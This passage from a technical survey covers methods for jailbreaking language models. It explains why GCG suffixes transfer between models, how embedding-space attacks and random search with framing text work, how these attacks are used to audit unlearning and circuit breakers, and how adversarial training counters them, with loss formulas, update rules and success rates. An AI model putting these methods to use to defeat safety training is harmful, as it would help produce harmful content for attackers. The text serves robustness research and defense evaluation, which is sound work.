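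The suffixes worked on some models, including MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta, the average gain was zero, which means that no suffix produced any increase, since decreases count as zero.

Meade and colleagues think the type of safety training explains the difference. Developers had trained the three resistant models on preferences between better and worse answers, whereas many of the vulnerable ones had only learned to imitate example answers. Imitation can teach a model to refuse plain requests without making it resistant to attacks. To show this, they trained a Llama-2 base model partly on replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model gave harmful replies to only 0.2 percent of plain requests, almost as few as the chat model, but GCG jailbroke it within the first few steps.

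The same copy is a test of the distillation conjecture. Meade and colleagues tried suffixes from 21 surrogates, or sets of surrogates, including this copy, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and almost nothing transferred. In this case, at least, imitating the target didn't make a model a good surrogate. Preference training isn't a complete explanation either, because OpenAI used it on GPT-3.5, and the researchers reproduced the transfer to that model. They found little transfer to GPT-4, but they draw few conclusions from closed models, because the developers could have added filters or patched the known attack.

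Resistant models were poor surrogates as well. Suffixes did not transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 13-billion-parameter version in either direction. Often there was little to transfer, since suffixes optimized directly on the larger model gained an average of 4 points on it, or one extra request out of 25. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, so better suffixes may exist.

Some of the disagreement about transfer comes from different standards for success. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes worked on 15.5 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 17.0 percent to GPT-4, and calls these rates substantial. Meade and colleagues also regard a gain of about 20 points as significant for a transferred suffix, but they dispute the claim that an attacker can reliably produce suffixes that work on most other models. Reliability matters to a researcher who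 tests a model's safety with a single transferred suffix, though it may not matter to an attacker who can try many suffixes and needs only one success.

### What makes a suffix transfer

Suffixes may transfer between models when they act on something the models share. One candidate is the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity. Researchers find it by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. Adding this pattern makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusals.

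Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how far each suffix pushes a request away from this direction:

push = a(request) · v − a(request + suffix) · v

Here a is the model's activity at the end of the prompt and v is the refusal direction. If a request scores 8 along this direction without a suffix and 3 with one, the push is 5.

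The team ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on four open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model, and tested each suffix on the other requests. A larger push was the best predictor of success on three of the four models. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a push one standard deviation larger was associated with odds of success about 37 times as high, after accounting for the request's own refusal score and other changes in activity. On Llama-3.2-1B, the odds were about three times as high. Similarity in meaning between two requests mattered little.

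Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. For transfer between models, the statistical analysis covers one pair, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. Push again predicted which suffixes would transfer from Llama to Qwen, but too few transferred in the other direction to analyze. Changing GCG's loss to reward a larger push raised the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B only slightly, from 1.4 to at most 2.1 percent.

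Yang and colleagues blame the loss function itself. GCG demands a particular opening even when the model would comply in other words. Suppose that the target for a haiku request is "Sure, here is a haiku", but a model that is willing to answer prefers to begin "Here's a short poem". If it gives the target a probability of 5 percent and its own opening 60 percent, the two losses are 3.00 and 0.51. The difference of 2.49 has nothing to do with refusal, yet the search keeps working to reduce it. Yang and colleagues call this the response pattern constraint:

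L(pattern) = L(target) − L(actual reply)

A second constraint comes from the later tokens in the target, which often only set the format. Models differ in whether they prefer bold headings or extra blank lines, for instance, so a search that enforces one format produces text suited to one model. Yang and colleagues divide the loss on the actual reply into the part that decides whether the model complies and the remaining "tail":

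L(actual reply) = L(compliance) + L(tail)

To address this, they asked for the desired opening in the prompt, so that the model's natural reply would match the target, and computed the loss only on the first few target tokens. They optimized universal attacks on 20 HarmBench requests, tested them on 200, and scored the responses with the HarmBench classifier. The table shows averages over three runs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the surrogate.

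| Model | Standard loss | Revised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (surrogate) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4% | 50.3% |

The revised loss greatly improved transfer to weaker models. On GPT-4 it more than doubled the success rate, but the attack still failed on more than six requests in seven. Almost all of the average improvement came from removing the response pattern constraint. Removing only that constraint raised the average success rate to 44.8 percent, while removing only the tail lowered it to 14.1 percent. Part of the gain may therefore come from the added instruction, which is ordinary language and needs no gradients.

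### Choosing a surrogate

Models that are harder to jailbreak may make better surrogates. In the experiments by Ball and colleagues, suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B, which resists GCG fairly well, transferred to the weaker Qwen model more often than the reverse. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defense against suffix attacks, compared three open models as surrogates and found that suffixes from Llama-3-8B transferred best to other architectures. But the search can fail on models that are harder to jailbreak, as it did on Llama-2-13B. Yang and colleagues' revised loss partly overcomes this problem, since it also made the attack on the surrogate far more successful.

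Combining several surrogates can also help, but GCG can add up gradients only from models that share a tokenizer, so Meade and colleagues couldn't combine Llama-2 with Gemma or Starling. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) avoids this problem by searching with only output probabilities instead of gradients, since models with different vocabularies can still score the same text. The paper reports that using a wider variety of surrogates greatly improves transfer to closed models.

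When a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private, attackers can use the public model as an unusually close surrogate. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the public model's internal activity helps predict which attacks will still work after fine-tuning, and its attack steers the search toward those. Fine-tuning can also prevent attacks from transferring. *Snare* reports that suffixes from the original model became ineffective after extra training designed to disrupt suffix searches.

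### Transfer to newer closed models

Optimized strings have failed in most of the recent tests on closed models from 2025. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested prompt injections against AI agents that handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. GCG optimized 15 tokens before and 15 after an instruction planted in the data the agent reads. An attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the planted instruction.

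The surrogate was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For the transfer test, the researchers chose 20 pairs, each made up of a user task and a planted instruction, on which GCG had succeeded at least once against the surrogate. Some attacks targeted a single pair, and others were universal.

| Target | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (surrogate) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
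| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the attacks kept about half their strength on a model with nearly 60 times as many parameters. They almost always failed on models from other families, even though the selection of tasks favored the attack. GPT-5's low figure reflects its own robustness as well as poor transfer, because even attacks that GPT-5 itself wrote and refined directly against a GPT-5 agent succeeded in less than 5 percent of trials. Hijacking an agent is a different task from obtaining a harmful answer, so the rates for jailbreaks could differ.

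Optimized images have transferred no better, even though an attacker can change pixel values in small steps, which avoids the main difficulty of using gradients on text. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) optimized an image on a model with 7 billion parameters and added it to harmful requests. On GPT-5, the success rate rose from 24 percent without the image to 26 percent with it. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 30 to 20 percent. The paper attributes these results to the difference in size between the 7-billion-parameter model and the targets. The researchers lacked the computing power to use a model closer to the targets in size.

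*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, says that attacks can transfer less well when the models have different architectures or tokenizers, or when the target is closed or has strong safety training.

The notes to a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, describe transfer more optimistically. They mention jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The notes don't cite a study, but the guest, Matt Fredrikson, co-authored the 2023 GCG paper, and the description fits that paper's results on the leading models of that time.

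### Transfer of plain-language attacks

Attacks in ordinary language seem to transfer to newer models much better than gibberish suffixes do. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies attacks and keeps the better ones, against a single open model. It then replayed 40 of the resulting attacks unchanged on closed models. On the OpenAI and Google models, 76.7 percent of the attacks produced harmful content, and 22.5 percent produced replies with the highest harm score. These are percentages of attacks, not requests, so they aren't directly comparable with GCG's success rates.

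Transfer was uneven in this study too. Attacks that worked on the weaker open models often failed on the largest one, and the paper recommends using large open models as surrogates.

*JailBound* (2026) reports lower but still considerable success rates. It optimizes an abstract "state" of an attack on Qwen2.5-14B, turns the result into a prompt, and sends that prompt to other models without further tuning. The averages were 20.8 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5 percent on GPT-4.1 and 36.2 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 41.2 percent on the open Llama-3.1-8B.

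A likely reason for the difference is that plain-language attacks depend on what the words mean, which any capable model understands, while a GCG suffix depends more on how a particular model processes unusual tokens. An evolutionary search also needs no gradients, even from the surrogate. Withholding a closed model's gradients therefore does little to stop these attacks.

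## Attacks on embeddings instead of text

A closed model's chat service accepts only text prompts, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't face this restriction. The model first converts each token into an embedding, and the person running it can replace those embeddings with any numbers they like. An embedding-space attack searches for numbers that make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

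In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023), Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues described this attack as a threat to open models in particular. The same group tested it more fully in *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024). A soft prompt is a sequence of embeddings that need not match any real tokens.

### One step of the attack

The attack leaves the weights and the request unchanged and adds a few embeddings after the request. Its loss is the same as GCG's. If eₜ stands for all the added numbers after t steps, the next step is

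eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α · sign(∇L(eₜ))

Here ∇L is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. The step size α was 0.001, so every number moves by 0.001 in the direction that should lower the loss, whether its gradient is large or small.

Suppose three of the numbers have gradients of 0.8, −0.02 and 0.3. The step lowers the first and third by 0.001 and raises the second by the same amount. The predicted change in the loss is −0.001 × (0.8 + 0.02 + 0.3), or about −0.001. But an embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so with 20 added embeddings the step changes 81,920 numbers at once. If their gradients had an average size of 0.01 (an invented figure), one step should lower the loss by about 0.8, as much as the best word swap in the haiku example for GCG.

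Taking the sign also keeps the step the same size when the whole gradient is very small or very large. In their 2023 experiments, Schwinn and colleagues needed about ten times as many steps when they didn't take the sign.

### Why embeddings are easier to search than text

GCG has to test 512 candidates per step because replacing a token is a large change whose effect the gradient predicts poorly. The embedding attack changes the embeddings so little at each step that the gradient usually predicts the effect well. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, tests no candidates and changes every position at once.

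By the earlier estimates for a 7-billion-parameter model, 200 steps take about 8.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, roughly one four-hundredth of a standard GCG run. Success often comes much sooner. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 2023 attack triggered the target for every AdvBench request after an average of 8.8 steps, which is about one ten-thousandth of a full GCG run. (GCG can also succeed before its last step, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.)

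The attacker also has far more inputs to choose from. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a model print a random string of 150 characters with a single optimized embedding, and more than 400 characters with ten. Each character came from a set of 94, so a 150-character string holds about 983 bits of information (150 × log₂ 94). A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds about 15 bits, and a 20-token suffix about 300, so there are vastly more such strings than 20-token suffixes. If the model always picks its most likely token, each suffix produces only one output, so most of these strings can't be produced by any 20-token suffix.

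### Results on open models

In the preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues tested four open models on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and LlamaGuard-7B, which other researchers use as a judge. They added 1, 5 or 20 embeddings, and optimized both individual attacks, each for a single request, and universal attacks, each for many requests together. Every run lasted 200 steps. They generated a reply at every tenth step, giving 20 replies per request, and searched the replies for refusal phrases.

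The table gives the success rates with 20 added embeddings. Two columns count a request as a success if any of the 20 replies passed. The other two use a single reply, taken either when the attack first triggered the target or at the end of the run.

| Model | Individual: first affirmative reply | Individual: any of 20 replies | Universal: last reply | Universal: any of 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
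| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68.5% | 100% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | 95.8% | 100% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 93.3% | 97.9% | 71.2% | 97.7% |

According to the paper's text, individual attacks had a 100 percent success rate on every model except Vicuna, where the rate was 99.4 percent. These rates hold only with the best number of embeddings for each model. On Llama-2, the rate was 89.4 percent with one embedding and 96.7 percent with five.

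Counting a run as successful if any of its 20 replies succeeds makes a large difference to the success rate on Llama-2. If the replies were independent, a success rate of only 20 percent per reply would be enough to reach 99 percent per run. They aren't independent, because they come from successive steps of the same search. Still, the 100 percent figure means only that every run produced at least one reply without a refusal phrase, not that the attack reliably controls the model.

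The researchers also placed the target ("Sure, here is" and so on) after the attacked input and had the model write the next 100 tokens, so the model did not have to produce the affirmative opening itself. Supplying that opening can help an attack even without optimized embeddings.

The generous count is fair for an attacker at home, who can try as often as they like, read 20 replies and keep the best. It is less fair for comparing results with attacks that other researchers judged on a single reply.

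Universal attacks also worked on new requests. After optimization on 130 requests, they succeeded against Llama-2 on at least 98.5 percent of the other 390 when a success on any reply counted. When only the last reply counted, they succeeded on 67 to 90 percent, depending on the number of embeddings. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks from the last step generally did worse than earlier ones, much as GCG suffixes transfer less well after long optimization.

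The published version of Schwinn and colleagues' paper replaced AdvBench with HarmBench and keyword matching with the HarmBench classifier. Individual attacks again had a 100 percent success rate on every model, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, when success in any of 20 replies counted. They took just over a second per request on average, while the four text attacks tested each averaged at least 200 seconds.

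Attacked models did not seem to write worse text. Their replies had lower perplexity than usual, meaning that the words were more predictable to a language model. But repetitive text is also predictable, and the 2023 paper mentions replies that kept repeating one phrase. Neither version of *Soft Prompt Threats* checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

### A stricter test in 2026

The same attack did much worse in a newer comparison. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) re-ran it on AdvBench. They judged one final reply per request and counted it as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled it harmful. They also tested GCG and their own attack.

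| Model | *Soft Prompt Threats*, by keywords | *Soft Prompt Threats*, by two judges | GCG, by two judges | New attack, by two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 69.8% | 46.2% | 29.0% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40.6% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 18.9% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82.7% | 18.1% | 23.5% | 75.6% |

On Llama-3.2, keyword matching gives the older attack a success rate more than four times as high as the two judges give it. By the judges' count, the attack did slightly worse than GCG on this model, so searching a continuous space doesn't guarantee a better attack.

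The new attack adds nothing after the request. It changes the embeddings of the request itself, with a penalty for moving them far:

L(E) = −log p(target | E) + λ · ‖E − E₀‖²

E₀ holds the original embeddings, E the changed ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most replies stayed on topic despite the changes to the embeddings. If a reply contains a refusal phrase, the attack starts again with a longer target, up to four times in all. These extra passes raised the keyword success rate by 19 to 38 percentage points, so part of the attack's lead comes from retrying. On HarmBench, its success rate by the two judges was only 38 to 50 percent.

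### Comparison with fine-tuning

Anyone who can change a model's input embeddings also has its weights, and could remove its refusals in simpler ways, such as fine-tuning it on harmful examples or editing its activations.

Schwinn and colleagues compared their universal embedding attack with fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 100 conversations in which people had tried to draw out harmful replies, the model complied with 88.8 percent of the test requests. The attack matched that rate after 30 steps and reached 93.6 percent after 90. It also used much less memory than fine-tuning and needed no examples of harmful answers, only affirmative openings.

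The published version reports a larger lead for the embedding attack, which matches fine-tuning's success rate after 9 steps and reaches 91.6 percent after 20. The fine-tuning figure is still exactly 88.8 percent, although the benchmark and the judge both changed, so it is unclear whether the researchers tested the fine-tuned model again. They also don't report how much higher fine-tuning's success rate would have been with more steps or data, and a step of one method may not take the same amount of compute as a step of the other.

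Comparing the number of steps leaves out fine-tuning's practical advantages. Fine-tuning produces an ordinary model that responds to text prompts, and its maker can share it with people who know nothing about attacks. A universal embedding attack is also reusable, and 20 embeddings make a very small file, but each user needs software that can insert them. The objection therefore seems right about malicious use, since the attack makes removing refusals faster but the people who can run it could already remove them.

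Embedding attacks are more useful for testing because they leave the weights alone, so a developer can examine the model they plan to release rather than an altered copy. They are also fast enough to run separately on every request in a benchmark. A tester looking for the worst a model might do needs a strong search more than a realistic one. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing open-weight models, includes embedding attacks alongside several kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

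### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker can't type an optimized embedding into a chat window, because it usually lies somewhere between the embeddings of real tokens. They also can't simply reuse it on another open model, since the same list of numbers means something different in each model's embedding space.

Schwinn and colleagues tried to convert optimized embeddings into text by replacing each one with the nearest real token, but this didn't produce effective attacks. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose that "poem" lies at 1.0, "verse" lies at 2.0, and the attack works best at 1.4. Rounding to the nearest token gives "poem". If the search began there, rounding undoes all of the optimizer's progress.

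The attack by Li and colleagues is an extreme case that moves the request's embeddings so little that rounding them returns the original request word for word. The researchers present this as an advantage because the visible prompt doesn't change. But the text also contains no trace of the attack, so sending it to a chat service would be the same as asking the harmful question directly.

Like embedding attacks, PEZ and GBDA search a continuous space, but they have to end with real tokens. They succeeded on at most 1 percent of harmful requests to Llama-2 in the original GCG tests. PEZ, with its repeated rounding, is especially close to an embedding attack. Both follow gradients through the same model, so the requirement to end with text probably accounts for most of the difference in success. However, Schwinn and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Simon Geisler and others that optimizes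 in a continuous space and still finds text attacks with some success.

They also used an embedding attack indirectly to produce jailbreaks in text. With a universal attack, they got Llama-2 to write jailbreaks for other models, generating 200 for each new request, and the success rate was 43.6 percent. Without the attack, Llama-2 generally refused to write jailbreaks, and the rate was zero. The gradients were useful here only for getting a model that would write jailbreaks, which an attacker could also get by fine-tuning a model or choosing one with weak safety training.

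### Searching for knowledge a model should have forgotten

Unlearning methods edit a trained model to remove particular information, such as private data or hazardous knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Asking the model directly is a weak test of whether this worked, because the model may only have learned to avoid the subject. An embedding attack can be a stronger test. For the test to be fair, the target response that the attack optimizes for must not contain the answer. In one experiment, Schwinn and colleagues always used "Sure, the answer is" as the target.

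Schwinn and colleagues ran their main test on a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with the help of GPT-4 and counted a question as answered if any reply contained the correct answer. Some attacks also read out the words suggested by the model's intermediate layers, in case those layers held information that did not reach the output.

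| Model and method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original model, asked once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack, normal output only | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack, intermediate layers included | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples, no attack | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack and random sampling combined | 38.2% |

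The unlearned model evidently kept much of what it was supposed to forget. But the best attack recovered little more than random sampling, which needs no gradients, and when the attack used only the normal output, it recovered slightly less than sampling did. Gradients did improve the success rate per try. A random sample contained the right answer 3.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 9.7 percent for a reply in which the attack had triggered its target.

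The comparison with the original model is also uneven, because the original had one try per question while the attack had up to 100. A tester who already knows the answer can recognize it when it appears once in 100 replies, but someone who doesn't would struggle to pick it out.

A second test used TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama-2 on these facts, made it unlearn some of them, and measured how many words its replies shared with the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised this overlap from less than 0.3 to about 0.5. In a separate experiment, they optimized a universal attack on 527 pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book. This attack raised the overlap on 100 new pairs from 0.11 to 0.22. They interpret this as extraction of training data, though some of the gain could come from the attack steering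 the model toward the book's names and style.

Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that embedding attacks are too powerful to test unlearning. They searched for embeddings that made a model print the correct answer to questions from TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors, and recorded how many embeddings they needed on average. On Llama-2, the average was 3.07 for a model that had never seen the facts, 2.95 for one that had learned them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for seven versions that had unlearned them. The differences were not statistically significant. A tester using this method would wrongly conclude that the first model knew the facts.

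This criticism applies less to *Soft Prompt Threats*, in which Schwinn and colleagues kept the answers out of the targets. Chen, Xu and colleagues used the answer itself as the target, so the optimizer could in effect write it into the embeddings, as it did with the random strings. Schwinn and colleagues also optimized universal attacks on some of the Harry Potter questions and tested them on others, where the best attack still recovered 28.6 percent of the answers. Their tests would still be stronger with the same control of running the attack on a model that never saw the material, which would show how many correct answers come from guessing many times.

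### The 2024 re-test of circuit breakers

Embedding attacks have also exposed weak tests of defenses. The best-known case concerns circuit breakers, a defense introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). The defense trains a model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. In the paper's own tests, an embedding attack succeeded on only 15.7 percent of requests against a protected Mistral-7B and 9.6 percent against a protected Llama-3-8B.

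Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found the low success rate suspicious. In other fields, such as image recognition, attacks that can change continuous inputs without limit should always succeed, so a low rate suggests a badly run attack. They switched to signed gradients, generated 20 replies per request during the search instead of one, and started the search from an ordinary instruction instead of a row of x's, which had led the models to print more x's.

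| Attack | Protected Mistral-7B | Protected Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed gradients and new starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with any of 20 replies counting | 100% | 100% |

The first two changes alone raised the success rate to more than half, with no extra computation. The final increase to 100 percent is harder to interpret, because judging 20 replies per request creates more chances for a false positive. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 successes by hand and found one false positive, on a request that had also produced harmful replies. They also found three false negatives among 20 failures. Judge error therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the increase, though the samples were small.

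The same attack reached 100 percent on Llama-2, Vicuna and an unprotected Mistral, so the result doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than ordinary safety training. They may have made the search harder, since the published version of *Soft Prompt Threats* used 2,000 steps on the protected models and 200 on the others. Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack unrealistically strong for judging closed models and recommend it as a sanity check on claims of robustness. The attack doesn't test how well circuit breakers resist text attacks.

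### Training against embedding attacks

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it to behave well under those attacks. With GCG this is very slow, because every training example needs its own long search. Ten steps of an embedding attack take about 4 × 10¹³ FLOPs on a 7-billion-parameter model, thousands of times less than a full GCG run, so developers can run a new attack on every example. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes how researchers have since extended the attacks from input embeddings to the model's inner layers.

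Training a model on altered embeddings that match no typed text may still protect it against text attacks, because changing the words of a prompt also changes its embeddings. If a model refuses throughout the region of embedding space around a harmful request, it will also refuse any rewording that falls inside that region. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves a version of this for a much simplified model that solves regression problems. In that proof, the guarantee against attacks on the original inputs gets tighter as the changes to the embeddings during training get larger. Real text attacks can still fall outside the region. The MixAT method therefore adds some text attacks to the training, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar running time for it.

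In one recent test on prompt injection, training with optimized embeddings worked less well than training on fixed text attacks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ignore instructions planted in its data. Training on fixed text attacks cut the success rate of injections from 98.1 to 1.8 percent. With six setups that optimized ten embeddings within each planted instruction, the rates were between 2.2 and 7.0 percent. One of the two best setups also lowered the model's score on a set of school math problems to 69.7 percent, compared with 84.4 percent after training on fixed attacks.

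These success rates were measured on ready-made injections, which may be the wrong test. When Chen, Peng and colleagues trained the model on text attacks that another language model had written and refined, the same injections succeeded 2.3 percent of the time, which was also no better than with training on fixed attacks. But across their experiments, this kind of training cut the success of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. Embedding-based training could also help against adaptive attacks, which tests on ready-made injections wouldn't show.

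## Random search using output probabilities

Random search requires only score access, meaning that the attacker can see how probable each word of a reply was, whereas embedding attacks require the model's weights. The attacker can change a suffix, check whether the model has become more likely to comply, and keep the changes that help.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) used this kind of search on Llama-2, Llama-3, GPT-4o and other models, with success rates of 96 to 100 percent. These rates don't measure the search alone, because the attack also surrounds every request with a fixed, handwritten framing text and often starts from a suffix that has already worked.

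### The search loop

The suffix starts as a row of 25 exclamation marks. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. Pick a random position and replace a few neighboring tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary.
2. Run the model and read the probability that its reply begins with "Sure".
3. Keep the change if that probability has risen, and undo it otherwise.

Suppose a model begins its reply to a haiku request with "Sure" 5 percent of the time. If a random change lowers this to 4 percent, the search discards it. If the next change raises it to 7 percent, the search keeps it, and later changes have to beat 7 percent.

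| | GCG | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| What the score covers | A whole opening phrase | The first word of the reply |
| Source of new tokens | The 256 with the best gradient scores at each position | The whole vocabulary, at random |
| Tokens changed at once | One | A few neighboring ones |
| Selection | Best of 512 candidates, even if worse than the current suffix | One candidate, kept only if better |
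| Usual maximum | 256,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates per run, with up to 10 runs |

Random search picks candidate changes by chance instead of using the gradient to shortlist them, so most candidates are useless. If one change in 300 helped (a made-up rate), 10,000 iterations would produce about 33 improvements. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried drawing only tokens with Latin characters, but the search did worse.

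On one A100 GPU, 4,000 iterations against Llama-3-8B took 20.9 minutes, so 10,000 would take about 52 minutes. A full GCG run takes roughly as long, although it tests 25 times as many candidates. One likely reason is that GCG can test candidates in large batches, whereas random search has to finish one test before starting the next. The framing text also makes each prompt longer.

### Framing text, search and starting suffix

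Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 50 AdvBench requests and counted a success only if GPT-4 scored the reply 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. On some models, they added the parts of the attack one at a time, which gives a rough idea of what each contributed. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Model | Framing text alone | With random search | With search and a starting suffix |
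|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% | – |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 100% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 70% | 100% | – |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B and 70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with an adapted text | 72% | – | 100% |

(For Llama-2-7B with random search, the running text of the paper gives 48 percent instead of 50.)

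On GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, the framing text was nearly sufficient by itself, so an attacker would hardly need a search. On Llama-3-8B, the text alone never succeeded, but adding the search jailbroke the model on every request. On Llama-2-7B, the attack also needed a good starting suffix for half of the requests.

Andriushchenko and colleagues start the search with a suffix found for an easier request to the same model, a step they call self-transfer. It also makes the search much shorter. On Llama-3-8B, most requests then took fewer than 200 iterations, and fewer than one in ten took 4,000. Those counts exclude the search that produced the starting suffix.

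The framing text can matter more than the search. On GPT-4o, the standard text never worked and random search barely helped, but an adapted version succeeded on 72 percent of requests without search. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the standard text succeeded on 8 percent of requests, or 12 percent with search and self-transfer, while a different text succeeded on 90 percent by itself.

Writing these texts also required access to output probabilities. The researchers refined the standard text piece by piece on GPT-3.5 Turbo, checking how each piece changed the probability of the desired first word. The query counts don't include this work.

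These tests leave several questions open because none runs the search without a framing text or gives GCG the same text. The text could also help the search even if its own success rate is zero. If it raised the probability of "Sure" from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would still refuse, but the search would have a much better starting point.

For the same reason, the paper's direct comparison with GCG is weak evidence about the value of gradients. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard set, the full attack succeeded on 90 percent against Llama-2-7B and GCG on 3 percent. On Vicuna-13B, the rates were 89 and 80 percent. GCG ran without the framing text or a starting suffix, and Llama-2 had a system prompt that emphasized safety.

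The choice of judge also affects the main success rates. The search stops when GPT-4 gives a response the top score, so it can stop too early if GPT-4 scores the response wrongly. With Llama-3-70B as the judge on the JailbreakBench requests, the full attack succeeded on 78 to 93 percent, depending on the model attacked. The researchers expect that the rates would return to 100 percent with more restarts and with Llama-3-70B's scores used to decide when to stop.

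### Searches without a hand-written start

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* introduces RAILS, an attack that uses neither gradients nor framing text. It starts from random tokens, tests 1,024 random changes per step and, like GCG, keeps the best one. The table shows success rates on HarmBench requests, as judged by a trained classifier. The figures for the other two attacks come from earlier work, including the five-attack comparison by Boreiko and colleagues.

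| Model | GCG | Random search with framing text | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.9% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.2% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Qwen-7B | 80.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 78.0% | 87.8% | 100% |

Random search can work without a framing text, though it may need many more tests. The search with a framing text is limited to 10,000 tests per run. RAILS, which uses no framing text, took 173 steps on average, or about 177,000 tests, to find its first jailbreak on Llama-2-7B. It took about 62,000 tests on Llama-3-8B and about 12,000 on Vicuna.

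The high success rates also depend on how RAILS selects its final prompts. It records every suffix it tests and keeps 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from random points in the search. It then collects full replies to those 100 and has a classifier choose up to 20 prompts for the final attack. This helps because a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful reply.

In a separate test on Llama-2-7B with 20-token suffixes, the full RAILS method succeeded on 80 percent of requests. With one final prompt instead of 20, it succeeded on 78 percent. RAILS also uses a modified loss that ignores later words of the target until the model produces the earlier ones, but removing this only lowered the rate to 77 percent. A version without any of these additions succeeded on 42 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from saving many candidates and checking their full replies. GCG could do the same,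 so this gain isn't evidence against using gradients.

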